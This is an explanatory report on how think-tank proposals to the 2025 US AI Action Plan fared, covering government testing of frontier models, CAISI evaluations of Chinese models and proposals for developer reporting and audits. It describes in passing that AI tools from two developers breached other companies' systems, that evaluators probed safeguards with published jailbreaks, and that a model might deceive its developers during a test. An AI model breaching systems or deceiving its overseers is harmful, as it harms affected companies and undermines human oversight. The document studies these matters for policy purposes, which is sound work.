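# Think-tank submissions to the 2025 America's AI Action Plan

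## The request for comment, the submitters and the plan

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan lists about a hundred steps for federal agencies to take to keep the United States' lead in artificial intelligence, including faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI to allies and government tests of the most capable models. Before drafting it, the administration asked the public what the plan should contain. It published 10,068 responses, most of them from private individuals. A small share were detailed proposals from think tanks and advocacy groups.

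A reader can trace eight of those proposals from submission to plan to what the government had done by late 2026. Five concern government testing of frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time), reporting and audit duties for AI developers, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, location checks on exported chips, and money for export enforcement together with limits on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The other three concern support for open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify), federal research on how models work and how to secure them, and special zones for data centres with security conditions.

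### From executive order to plan

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which gave the president's science adviser, AI adviser and national security adviser 180 days to produce an action plan.

The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) was a two-page notice issued on 6 February on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which led the drafting. It listed about twenty topics, from chips and energy to intellectual property and export controls, and left respondents free to raise others. Biosecurity was not listed, though the final plan has a section on it. Each person or institution could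 send one reply of at most 15 pages by 15 March, and had to include a statement letting the government reuse the contents without attribution. Because the drafters had no duty to acknowledge submissions, it is harder to tell whether a line in the plan that resembles one in a submission came from it.

The White House (2025) announced on 24 April that OSTP had published the comments. In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute (AISI) the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so AISI in the submissions and CAISI in the plan are the same office. The plan followed on 23 July, and Trump signed three executive orders on AI the same day.

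Early reports gave a lower number of comments than the government's own page. The Federal Register website showed more than 8,700 on 18 March, according to *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* by IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals. The law firm Mintz put the total at 8,755 on 21 March in *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025). NITRD, the federal coordination office that collected the comments, lists 10,068 on its page, after staff removed duplicates and irrelevant messages.

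The gap probably exists because replies arrived by several routes. The formal notice mentioned only email and post, but the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) also invited comments online. Some organizations used the federal comment portal. For example, *National Science Foundation’s Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025), a letter from the teachers' union NEA, is marked as filed through Regulations.gov. If so, 8,755 is the portal's count, and replies sent by email or post are additional. This is an inference because neither Mintz nor NITRD breaks the total down by route, and a backlog at the portal could account for some of the gap.

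### The organizations

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a nonpartisan Washington think tank that works to speed up science, technology and construction. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) shares much of that agenda but is right of centre, which puts it politically closer to the administration. Both are enthusiastic about building AI quickly and interested in securing it, a combination that doesn't fit the common picture of a safety group or an industry lobby.

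Other submitters focus on the risks of AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation is an advocacy group led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman. The Future of Life Institute is best known for its March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. A smaller group, the Center for AI Policy, concentrated on catastrophic risks and asked for outside national security audits of advanced AI, as GovTech's *Govt., Industry Respond to Federal Info Request on AI Plan* reported.

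The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) treat AI mainly as a matter of national power. Both wanted the government to work with AI companies and intelligence agencies on security threats, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal that compared the submissions.

Free-market groups included the R Street Institute, the Technology Policy Institute and the Center for Data Innovation. The Center for Data Innovation argued that export controls were hurting American firms without slowing China much. Civil-liberties groups included the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which are concerned about surveillance, discrimination and government purchases of AI that does not work.

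These outlooks are a poor guide to what a group asked for on any particular point. The Center for Data Innovation was sceptical of trade controls but wanted to keep AISI, with a narrower focus. CNAS, CSET and the Center for Democracy & Technology all wanted the United States to stay at the frontier of open models, and all feared that Chinese models would otherwise spread authoritarian values abroad. So when the plan matches a request, several groups with quite different politics may have made it.

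### What the respondents asked for

IFP released a searchable database of the comments five days after they came out and described its contents in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). Its staff used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the submissions. About 93% of the 10,068 submissions (9,313) came from individuals, and around 95% of those concerned AI and copyright, many of them discussing the effect on artists. IFP judged more than nine in ten of the individual comments to be extremely short and without substance. It identified 721 submissions from organizations as the most likely to contain policy ideas.

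| Topic | Recommendations | Share of 4,784 | A common request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 | 24% | Lease federal land for data centres |
| Security | 721 | 15% | Set security standards for frontier AI companies |
| Talent and education | 662 | 14% | Ease immigration for AI specialists |
| Evidence of risks | 605 | 13% | Fund a government centre that tests models |
| Government procurement | 476 | 10% | Approve AI products for federal use faster |
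| Basic science | 462 | 10% | Spend more on fundamental AI research |
| Export controls | 194 | 4% | Raise the budget of the enforcement bureau |
| Open source | 156 | 3% | Pay for the development of open models |

A recommendation could have more than one topic, so the shares overlap. The table also leaves out two of the three most popular topics, "standards & regulation" and "data & IP", because IFP gave details only for subjects near its own interests. IFP was itself a submitter. Its count also gives a one-line suggestion the same weight as a detailed programme. The think tanks leaned towards security and export controls, but export controls made up only about one in 25 of all the recommendations counted. Synthetic DNA screening is not among the common themes IFP lists.

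Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, sorted the same responses by worldview. They read 45 closely and had a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, classify all 10,068. The model classed each sender as a large technology company, a smaller one or "civil society", and gave each response up to two of six labels: accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI and national security hawk. In a trial, it agreed with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on the type of sender in about 99% of cases and on the worldview in about 85%. After some corrections by hand, the final tally was 16 responses from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones (including venture capital firms) and 9,318 from civil society. The other 485 were excluded as unserious, off-topic or too vague.

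The study found that companies broadly agreed on American leadership and light regulation, and often wanted federal law to override state AI laws, but disagreed on much else. Venture capital firms were the most hostile to rules. Microsoft and IBM favoured voluntary standards, and Anthropic was unusual among the large firms in pressing for mandatory safety tests. Civil society groups wanted enforceable rights, audits for bias and ways for people to seek redress.

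However, that last finding is weak evidence about the think tanks. "Civil society" here includes private individuals, trade associations, state governments and firms such as PepsiCo, and the eleven universities, advocacy groups and think tanks that Carvão and colleagues read closely do not include IFP, FAI, CNAS or CSET. The researchers also instructed the model to label as a national security hawk any comment that stressed American leadership in international competition, but the government had asked in its request how to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". To some degree, the label must therefore reflect how much a respondent borrowed the government's wording.

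The two analyses also used different standards for excluding comments. IFP was looking for actions an agency could take and set aside thousands of individual comments as insubstantial, while Carvão and colleagues required only a clear opinion and discarded fewer than 500. In both analyses, copyright was by far the most common concern among individuals. The plan contains nothing on it, as IAPP's *AI in every home* pointed out, so volume alone evidently did not decide what the plan included.

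### The plan and its legal force

The plan has three parts, which it calls pillars. "Accelerate AI Innovation" covers deregulation, open models, research, model evaluation and the government's own use of AI. "Build American AI Infrastructure" covers data centres, electricity, chip factories, skilled workers and cybersecurity. "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security" covers the export programme, export controls, tests of frontier models for national security risks, and biosecurity. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* counted 15, 8 and 7 subsections in the three pillars, respectively. Nearly every subsection consists of a short argument followed by a bulleted list headed "Recommended Policy Actions", often with the name of the lead agency.

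IAPP noted that the plan is advisory and has no force of law. It cannot oblige a company to do anything, it appropriates no money, and an agency that ignores it breaks no rule. It sets out how the president's advisers want agencies to use the powers and budgets they already have. Dean Ball, who helped draft it, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *America’s AI Action Plan* of working with "the tools we have in front of us now". Steidler, in *Five Things to Know from Today’s White House AI Action Plan*, noted that the plan does not call for large federal appropriations. If a think tank's proposal needed a new statute or a bigger budget, the plan could therefore at most endorse it.

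The three executive orders of 23 July bind federal agencies. They concern ideological bias in AI the government buys, permits for data centres, and exports of American AI. Of the eight proposals, only the data centre zones come close to the subject of an order. For the others, inclusion in the plan was only a recommendation.

Counts of the plan's recommendations differ. The White House (2025) cited "over 90 Federal policy actions" on the day of release, and later reviewers count 103. The figures are compatible, and the difference probably depends on what counts as one action. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the full text, which has 58 bullets in the first pillar, 29 in the second and 16 in the third, for a total of 103. But one bullet, on building and maintaining national security evaluations, appears word for word under both frontier models and biosecurity, and the last of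 the four bullets on the electricity grid mostly restates the other three. Merging entries like these lowers the total, and counting an action once for each agency involved would raise it well above 103.

### Requested, written in, carried out

Four grades describe how a request fared. Suppose, for example, that a think tank had asked the Department of Veterans Affairs to require accuracy tests for every AI tool in its hospitals.

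| Grade | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | The plan directs the same action | The department is to require the tests |
| Weakened | The plan has the same aim in softer or narrower form | The department is to consider a voluntary testing guide |
| Absent | The plan has nothing on the matter | No passage deals with AI tools in hospitals |
| Contrary | The plan or the government did the opposite | The department abolishes the tests it already has |

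A single verb often determines whether the plan adopts a proposal or weakens it. Agencies are to "mandate" access to language models for staff who would benefit from it, but the national standards institute, NIST, need only "consider" turning its deepfake evaluation programme into a formal guideline.

The measures people asked for, the measures in the plan and the measures agencies carried out often differ. Thousands of people asked for action on copyright, but the plan includes none. The plan recommends helping a financial market for computing power to mature, modelled on spot and forward markets in other goods, but no federal market of that kind existed a year later, according to Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Agency action can also come before the plan. The Energy Department identified 16 possible federal sites for data centres in April 2025, three months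 before the plan recommended that agencies look for some. A submission that asked for such sites in March would match the plan but might have had no effect on it.

The Wilson Center, a research institute that Congress chartered, audited all 103 recommendations as they stood on 27 August 2026, counting only progress that the public record could confirm. It found 7 completed, 54 partly implemented, 9 in progress and 33 not publicly verifiable. The audit describes the movement on 70 recommendations as significant progress, and it is respectable for a first year. But the categories are generous, since "completed" means only that an agency produced the administrative output, such as a programme or a set of guidelines, whether or not anything changed as a result. The 33 unverifiable items may include classified work as well as work that nobody has begun.

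Agencies made the most progress on recommendations they could carry out by issuing a document. The audit found much less progress on those that depended on construction, new money or the agreement of companies and foreign governments. By the cut-off date, the Commerce Department had received 78 applications for its AI export programme but had not publicly named any priority packages. On infrastructure, the audit found selected sites, funding offers and data centre projects enrolled in FAST-41, a federal process meant to speed up permits, but no measurable cut in permitting times and no completed data centre that it could attribute to the plan.

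## Government testing of frontier models

Of the eight proposals, government testing of frontier models required the least action from Congress. An office for it already existed and had access agreements with two leading developers, and voluntary tests needed no new law. But as of spring 2025, the new administration had given no assurance that it would keep the office.

### What a national-security evaluation measures

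A national-security evaluation tests whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a chemical or biological weapon. Evaluators give the model tasks and score what it does.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, shows how government testing works in cybersecurity. One of its tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the evaluators give the model a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and ask it to build the most powerful attack it can. The model earns some credit for crashing the program, more for reading and writing the program's memory, and the most for running its own code on the target.

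CAISI ran the capability tests on American models with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, because blocked requests would have hidden what the models can do. It tested safeguards separately, on the versions the public can use. For cybersecurity, evaluators made 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, first on their own and then with the most effective of 30 published "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a refusal.

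Biology and chemistry are harder to test because evaluators can't let a volunteer make a pathogen to see whether the model's advice works. Instead, they try to estimate "uplift", the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. Some tests don't measure uplift. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2, for example, recorded whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A poor result on that test shows that a model has weak safeguards, but not that it can help build a weapon.

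### Why AISI's future was in doubt

AISI grew out of Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. According to a timeline by the EA Crux Project, a wiki, AISI signed agreements on 29 August 2024 that gave it access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. That November, it and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, leaving AISI as the surviving part of a policy he had rejected. The plan, published that July, said that the order had foreshadowed "an onerous regulatory regime".

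Job cuts were a second threat. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) asked agencies to spare AI specialists from any cuts, because people laid off in a general efficiency drive would be hard to rehire.

The word "safety" probably did not help AISI either. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) paper *Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025) criticized policy debates for mixing up safety and security with "AI ethics", which it said often meant making models repeat politically correct opinions. Anyone who wanted the administration to keep AISI therefore had good reason to present its work as national security, and the submissions from IFP, FAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation all did so.

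### What the think tanks asked for

The Institute for Progress (2025) wanted the administration to keep AISI but change its role. It argued that the government was short of knowledge about AI. Security officials would need timely information about unreleased American models and adversaries' models, but few people can interpret such information, and the leading companies know far more than anyone outside them. It added that AISI already had a strong technical team, and that its parent agency, NIST, could hire flexibly, paid well by government standards and had the trust of industry.

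NIST is not a security agency, however, and IFP expected AISI to drift towards writing general guidelines unless the White House showed a strong demand for something else. It proposed that the commerce secretary or the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy for the president, give AISI an explicit mission:

- to work out what American and adversary models can do, using technical information such as unreleased model weights and the specifications of foreign chips;
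- to predict what this means for national security, and report on it regularly and on demand to the officials who make decisions;
- to advise on the technical side of policy, such as the parameters that define which chips fall under export controls.

FAI supported AISI's work on voluntary standards and evaluations, and wanted the government to "explicitly require" AISI to test foreign open-weight models such as those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. FAI regarded frontier models as an early warning of what models that anyone can download will be able to do, because it expected the abilities of the best closed models to spread as computing gets cheaper. It noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently described their best models as close to dangerous capabilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

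FAI asked AISI and the national laboratories to develop benchmarks with industry so that officials could measure models against a "dual-use" threshold. The benchmarks would also determine which companies had to report to the government. FAI wanted a public tracker, updated in real time, of the best closed and open-weight models on each capability and at each size, so that policymakers could see when a capability had moved from a large closed model to a small open one. It also wanted an AI Operations Center, coordinated by a senior NSC official, to watch frontier developments around the clock.

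Americans for Responsible Innovation was closer to IFP. The group wanted AISI to keep the White House informed about how advances in AI were changing the risks, and to test foreign models such as DeepSeek R1 to judge how large the American lead was. The results would go directly to the NSC and OSTP where appropriate. The group also asked for enough funding and high enough salaries to compete with private companies for staff. Besides security, it cited a commercial reason, arguing that businesses will adopt AI fully only once it can reliably avoid major errors, and that China's own safety institute was already working on reliability with top researchers.

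CNAS and CSET called for joint work on security threats, and the Center for Data Innovation supported a narrower AISI. Both positions favored keeping the institute, so its survival cannot be credited to any single submission.

### What the June 2025 renaming settled

The Commerce Department turned AISI into CAISI on 3 June 2025, before the plan came out, and published a new list of tasks for it. SSTI, an organization that follows science and technology policy, reported that CAISI would be industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. It would also help industry write voluntary standards and make voluntary agreements with developers.

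Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the change. He praised the focus on security vulnerabilities and on the risks of both domestic and foreign models, and said Congress now had to make sure CAISI had "sufficient resources and authority". The administration had therefore decided, seven weeks before the plan, to keep the office, focus it on security, include foreign models in its work and make companies' participation voluntary. If the submissions influenced these decisions, they did so between March and June. The plan confirmed the decisions and gave them the president's backing.

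### The plan's wording, item by item

The most important of the plan's passages on testing is a subsection of the third pillar that covers national security risks in frontier models. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the first action is to evaluate frontier systems for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". CAISI leads, with help from agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in CBRN weapons and explosives. CAISI is also to assess the dangers of using adversaries' AI systems in the American economy, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger. The subsection also calls for giving priority to recruiting leading researchers, and for building, maintaining and updating as necessary a set of national security evaluations.

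The first pillar also directs CAISI to "conduct research and, as appropriate, publish evaluations" of how closely Chinese frontier models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship. The words "as appropriate" allow CAISI to withhold the results. None of the three submissions proposed this specific task, though IFP had complained that DeepSeek's applications spread propaganda.

A separate subsection of the plan, on building "an AI evaluations ecosystem", mostly concerns ordinary testing of AI for government and industry. Agencies are to publish guidelines, support the science of measurement, invest in testbeds and convene meetings of agencies and researchers at least twice a year. The subsection's introduction suggests that regulators should over time "explore the use of evaluations" when they apply existing law to AI, which is the closest the plan comes to attaching a legal consequence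 to a test result.

| Request | The plan's wording | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the office and have it test American frontier models for security risks | "Evaluate", with CAISI leading | Adopted |
| Test adversaries' models, including open-weight ones | "Evaluate and assess" | Adopted |
| Report directly to national security decision-makers | CAISI works "in collaboration with" security agencies; no reporting line | Weakened |
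| Advise on technical parameters for export controls | Nothing | Absent |
| Build benchmarks that define CBRN thresholds | "Build, maintain, and update" evaluations; no thresholds | Weakened |
| Publish a real-time tracker of capabilities | Nothing | Absent |
| Open a round-the-clock AI Operations Center | "Prioritize, collect, and distribute" intelligence on foreign projects only | Weakened |
| Recruit leading technical staff | "Prioritize the recruitment" | Adopted |
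| Increase the office's funding | Nothing | Absent |

Some of these grades are debatable. The plan's passage on foreign systems never mentions open-weight models, but "adversaries' AI systems" plainly covers DeepSeek, so FAI got what it asked for. The CBRN benchmarks are a closer call. FAI wanted an agreed line between safe and dangerous, and the plan includes only tests. An optimistic reader might still count the request as adopted, because CAISI could build a threshold into the evaluations it is to maintain under the plan.

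More than one submitter backed each of the three adopted requests, and all three cost little. The requests the plan left out would have required new money, an ongoing public product, or giving CAISI a role in another office's decisions.

### Whether voluntary testing achieves anything

None of this binds developers. A company can decline to hand over its model, hand it over a day before release, or proceed regardless of the results. Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan*, a response from a coalition of companies and non-profit groups, welcomed the plan's support for evaluations but found that the plan has no independent way of assuring people that the private systems they use are safe and secure.

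Supporters of the voluntary approach can reply that the government needs access to models and expertise before it makes testing mandatory. A law requiring companies to submit their models would achieve little if the government employed nobody able to test them, and IFP based its case for AISI on that shortage. Badly designed mandatory tests could do more harm than well-designed voluntary ones. Companies are also more likely to share unreleased models and research with an office that cannot punish them for what it finds.

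CAISI's record partly supports this reply. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI compared the Chinese model with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, all with their outer safeguards off. Ordinary customers cannot get those versions, so the companies must have cooperated. CAISI does not need anyone's consent to test foreign open-weight models. It downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own servers.

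But this argument is about the order in which to do things. It leaves open what should happen when a test finds something alarming, and it gets weaker as the government's expertise grows. Events in the summer of 2026 also showed that an agreement guarantees little. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers that had signed agreements with AISI in 2024, had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. A compulsory test might have missed the problem too, so the incidents don't settle whether testing should be compulsory. FAI wanted compulsory disclosures alongside voluntary testing.

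### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

The part of the plan on foreign models produced the most visible results. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that several DeepSeek models trailed American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. It also warned about censorship and the rapid growth in the use of Chinese models worldwide. These topics closely match the plan's instructions, which also cover the adoption of foreign systems. Two months later, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

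In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). It was still the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had assessed, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) noted.

Estimating the lag in months requires a single scale for models that have not all taken the same tests. CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses the pattern of successes and failures to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points better solves it about 91% of the time. The lag is the time since an American model first reached the same level.

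GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026 from Z.ai, another Beijing company. CAISI found it probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at that point. Its general ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its ability in cyberattacks to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That makes lags of about six months and four months. It is tempting to read a closing gap into the fall from eight months to six, but two models are thin evidence for a trend. The scores themselves show why the choice of test matters so much:

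| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on V8) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
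| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The Chinese models look level with the American ones on the science questions, which are public and which all five models answer almost perfectly. But GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as Mythos Preview on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. Although Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test. This is a good argument for the government writing its own tests, since developers can train on public ones, deliberately or not.

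GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, but it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that were not worded maliciously. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. These results are a best case for its safeguards, because the model is open-weight and anyone who runs it on their own machines can remove the refusals.

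Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 weeks later, on 16 July 2026, and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, appeared on 23 July, before the weights were due. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report, so small differences between the two publications mean little. Kimi K3 did not get as far as running its own code on the target for any of the 41 flaws, while the most cyber-capable models did so for 20 on average.

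The joint team also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 step 11, while the leading American models reached 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done before. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone gives it a way in and tells it to attack. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is weaker evidence about well-protected companies. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

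Together, these reports come close to the tracker that FAI wanted. They chart the best American and Chinese models over time and appear within weeks of a release. But they are published only occasionally, and they measure general ability and cyberattack ability. They cover only refusals on biology and don't cover nuclear weapons at all.

### Benchmarks and agreements

Testing in chemistry has made some progress. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described DualChem, a set of 600 questions on subjects with both harmless and harmful uses, such as molecular design and synthesis. Scale AI, which builds tests for AI systems, developed it under a February 2025 research agreement with the government, which chose chemistry as the subject. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which got roughly half the questions right, with the best at 67%. The models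 usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a harmful use, and their willingness did not depend on how the risk compared with the benefit.

DualChem is the closest match to the CBRN benchmarks FAI had in mind, and it took 20 months. It measures how much models help and where their safeguards are lacking, but its scores don't show at what point help becomes dangerous. The government was still working on the method at the end of the year. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comments on a draft.

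"SI" there stands for "super intelligence". Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, reported in September that Trump had ordered the change of term, while technology executives signed a voluntary framework for regulating themselves. CAISI accordingly became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's primary point of contact for testing, the same role the Commerce Department described in June 2025.

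On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026). Together with the 2024 agreements, these bring most of the leading American laboratories into the voluntary system.

### Staff, independence and the use of results

The office has not grown to match. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it in November 2026 as "tiny", without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. The uplift draft that followed two weeks later is guidance on method, and the DualChem results came from Scale, so neither contradicts that description. The office evidently lacked the sufficient resources that Carson had set as a condition, and it had not built a large team despite the plan's call for leading researchers.

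ABC News also reported that staff were answering to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence. This is awkward for IFP, which had asked for a direct line to decision-makers. Officials who receive results quickly can act on them, but if an office reports to political staff and publishes nothing, outsiders cannot check whether its findings are sound or were influenced by pressure.

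Other agencies have one formal route to CAISI's expertise. According to NIST, an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, is meant to support evaluation when agencies acquire AI through GSA's USAi platform. The agreement is not evidence that a test result has ever changed a purchase.

The July 2025 plan gave CAISI the lead in evaluating cyber risks, the most urgent of the risks, but CAISI no longer has that role. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up classified tests of frontier models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explained that the director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it. If a model does, participating developers are asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before they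 release it to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure.

The order gives the government a fixed period of access before release, which the plan did not, but participation is still voluntary. The White House settled the details in early August but had still not made them public in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists objected that outsiders could not catch errors when one official both sets and applies the standard. It proposed that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, check the assessments, and that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

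## Reporting, audits and other duties on AI developers

Several groups asked the White House to go beyond voluntary tests and require developers to report to the government, allow audits or build in safeguards. One of the more detailed proposals came from FAI, a think tank politically close to the administration. It would have restored part of an order that Trump had revoked less than eight weeks earlier.

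### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of Biden's Executive Order 14110 made the largest AI developers report to the government. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), the commerce secretary was to demand regular information from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showed an intent to. Roughly, that means a general-purpose model powerful enough to pose a serious security risk. The companies had to report:

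- training runs under way or planned, and how they protected those runs from intruders;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they kept them secure;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of AI to influence events, and self-replication. Anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and capacity.

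Who had to report depended on computing power. The default threshold for a model was 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. For a cluster, it was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to train a model that reached the 10^26 threshold. The commerce secretary could revise all these thresholds.

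Nothing in section 4.2 required a company to get permission before training or releasing a model, or to stop if a test went badly.

### How FAI would have changed it

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) wanted to restore the section but replace its compute threshold with a capability test. A company would have to make disclosures only if, for example, its model significantly advanced the state of the art on the dual-use benchmarks that FAI wanted AISI to help develop.

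This would fix a weakness in the Biden order, which relied on computing power, a rough guide to danger. The order's threshold of 10^26 operations can miss a more capable model that was trained efficiently, while covering a huge but mediocre one.

But a company knows before training starts how much computing power it will use, and learns only afterwards what the model can do. FAI kept the Biden order's wording about companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" such models, and it's hard to see how a benchmark score could apply to an intention. Also, if only models that advance the state of the art count, as in FAI's example, the second company to reach a dangerous level would have no obligations to the government, although its model could do just as much damage. A fixed danger threshold would cover both companies.

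In a May 2026 letter to the White House, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) warned that a threshold based only on a model's characteristics could become obsolete. The group proposed considering developers that had spent at least $100 million in total on computing. Officials could apply that test before a model exists, but it would miss a small company that developed a dangerous capability cheaply.

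The legal power for FAI's plan already existed. Biden had based section 4.2 on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center described as a Cold War-era law that gives the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. FAI pointed to section 705 of that act, which lets the government demand information from companies. The revived section 4.2 would have produced regular reports on fixed subjects, while the government could use section 705 to ask a single company specific questions at short notice.

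The AI Operations Center would have been the main user of those answers. FAI proposed a "Situational Awareness" room where the Defense Department, Homeland Security, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would assess risks as they arose. It would operate 24 hours a day as a counterpart to TRAINS, an existing taskforce that tests AI for national security risks.

If a company's new model turned out to be unexpectedly good at designing viruses, the company would have to disclose this under the revived section 4.2. The centre could demand the test records under section 705 and brief the National Security Council that day, while AISI began the slower work of testing the model itself. Without compulsory disclosure, the centre would have to rely on intelligence, public announcements and whatever companies chose to share.

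### What the safety groups asked for

The Center for AI Policy made the strongest request on audits. Its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) called third-party national security audits of advanced AI the "number one priority", and its press release, *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025), specified that they should be mandatory. Third-party audits go further than FAI's disclosures, since a company that reports on itself can overlook a problem or play it down. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a nonpartisan research organization, made a milder request. Its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) asked for NIST to publish guidance that would help companies encourage independent testing.

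The groups disagreed most about incident reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) called for NIST to define the security incidents that companies must always report. These would include break-ins to AI systems or training data, exploitable flaws in models, cyber threats that AI generated or amplified, and incidents involving AI in critical infrastructure. Companies would have 72 hours to report a critical incident through a secure portal, with details of its impact, the systems affected and the steps taken to limit the damage. The institute did not propose a penalty for failing to report, and NIST writes standards rather than enforcing them, so the scheme would probably have needed backing from another agency or Congress.

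Americans for Responsible Innovation asked only for a voluntary system through which frontier developers could confidentially tell policymakers about dangerous or harmful AI behaviour. Its request was softer than the Future of Life Institute's but broader in one respect, because it would clearly cover a model that deceived its developers during a test. Such a case would fit less easily into the Institute's list, which consists mostly of security breaches.

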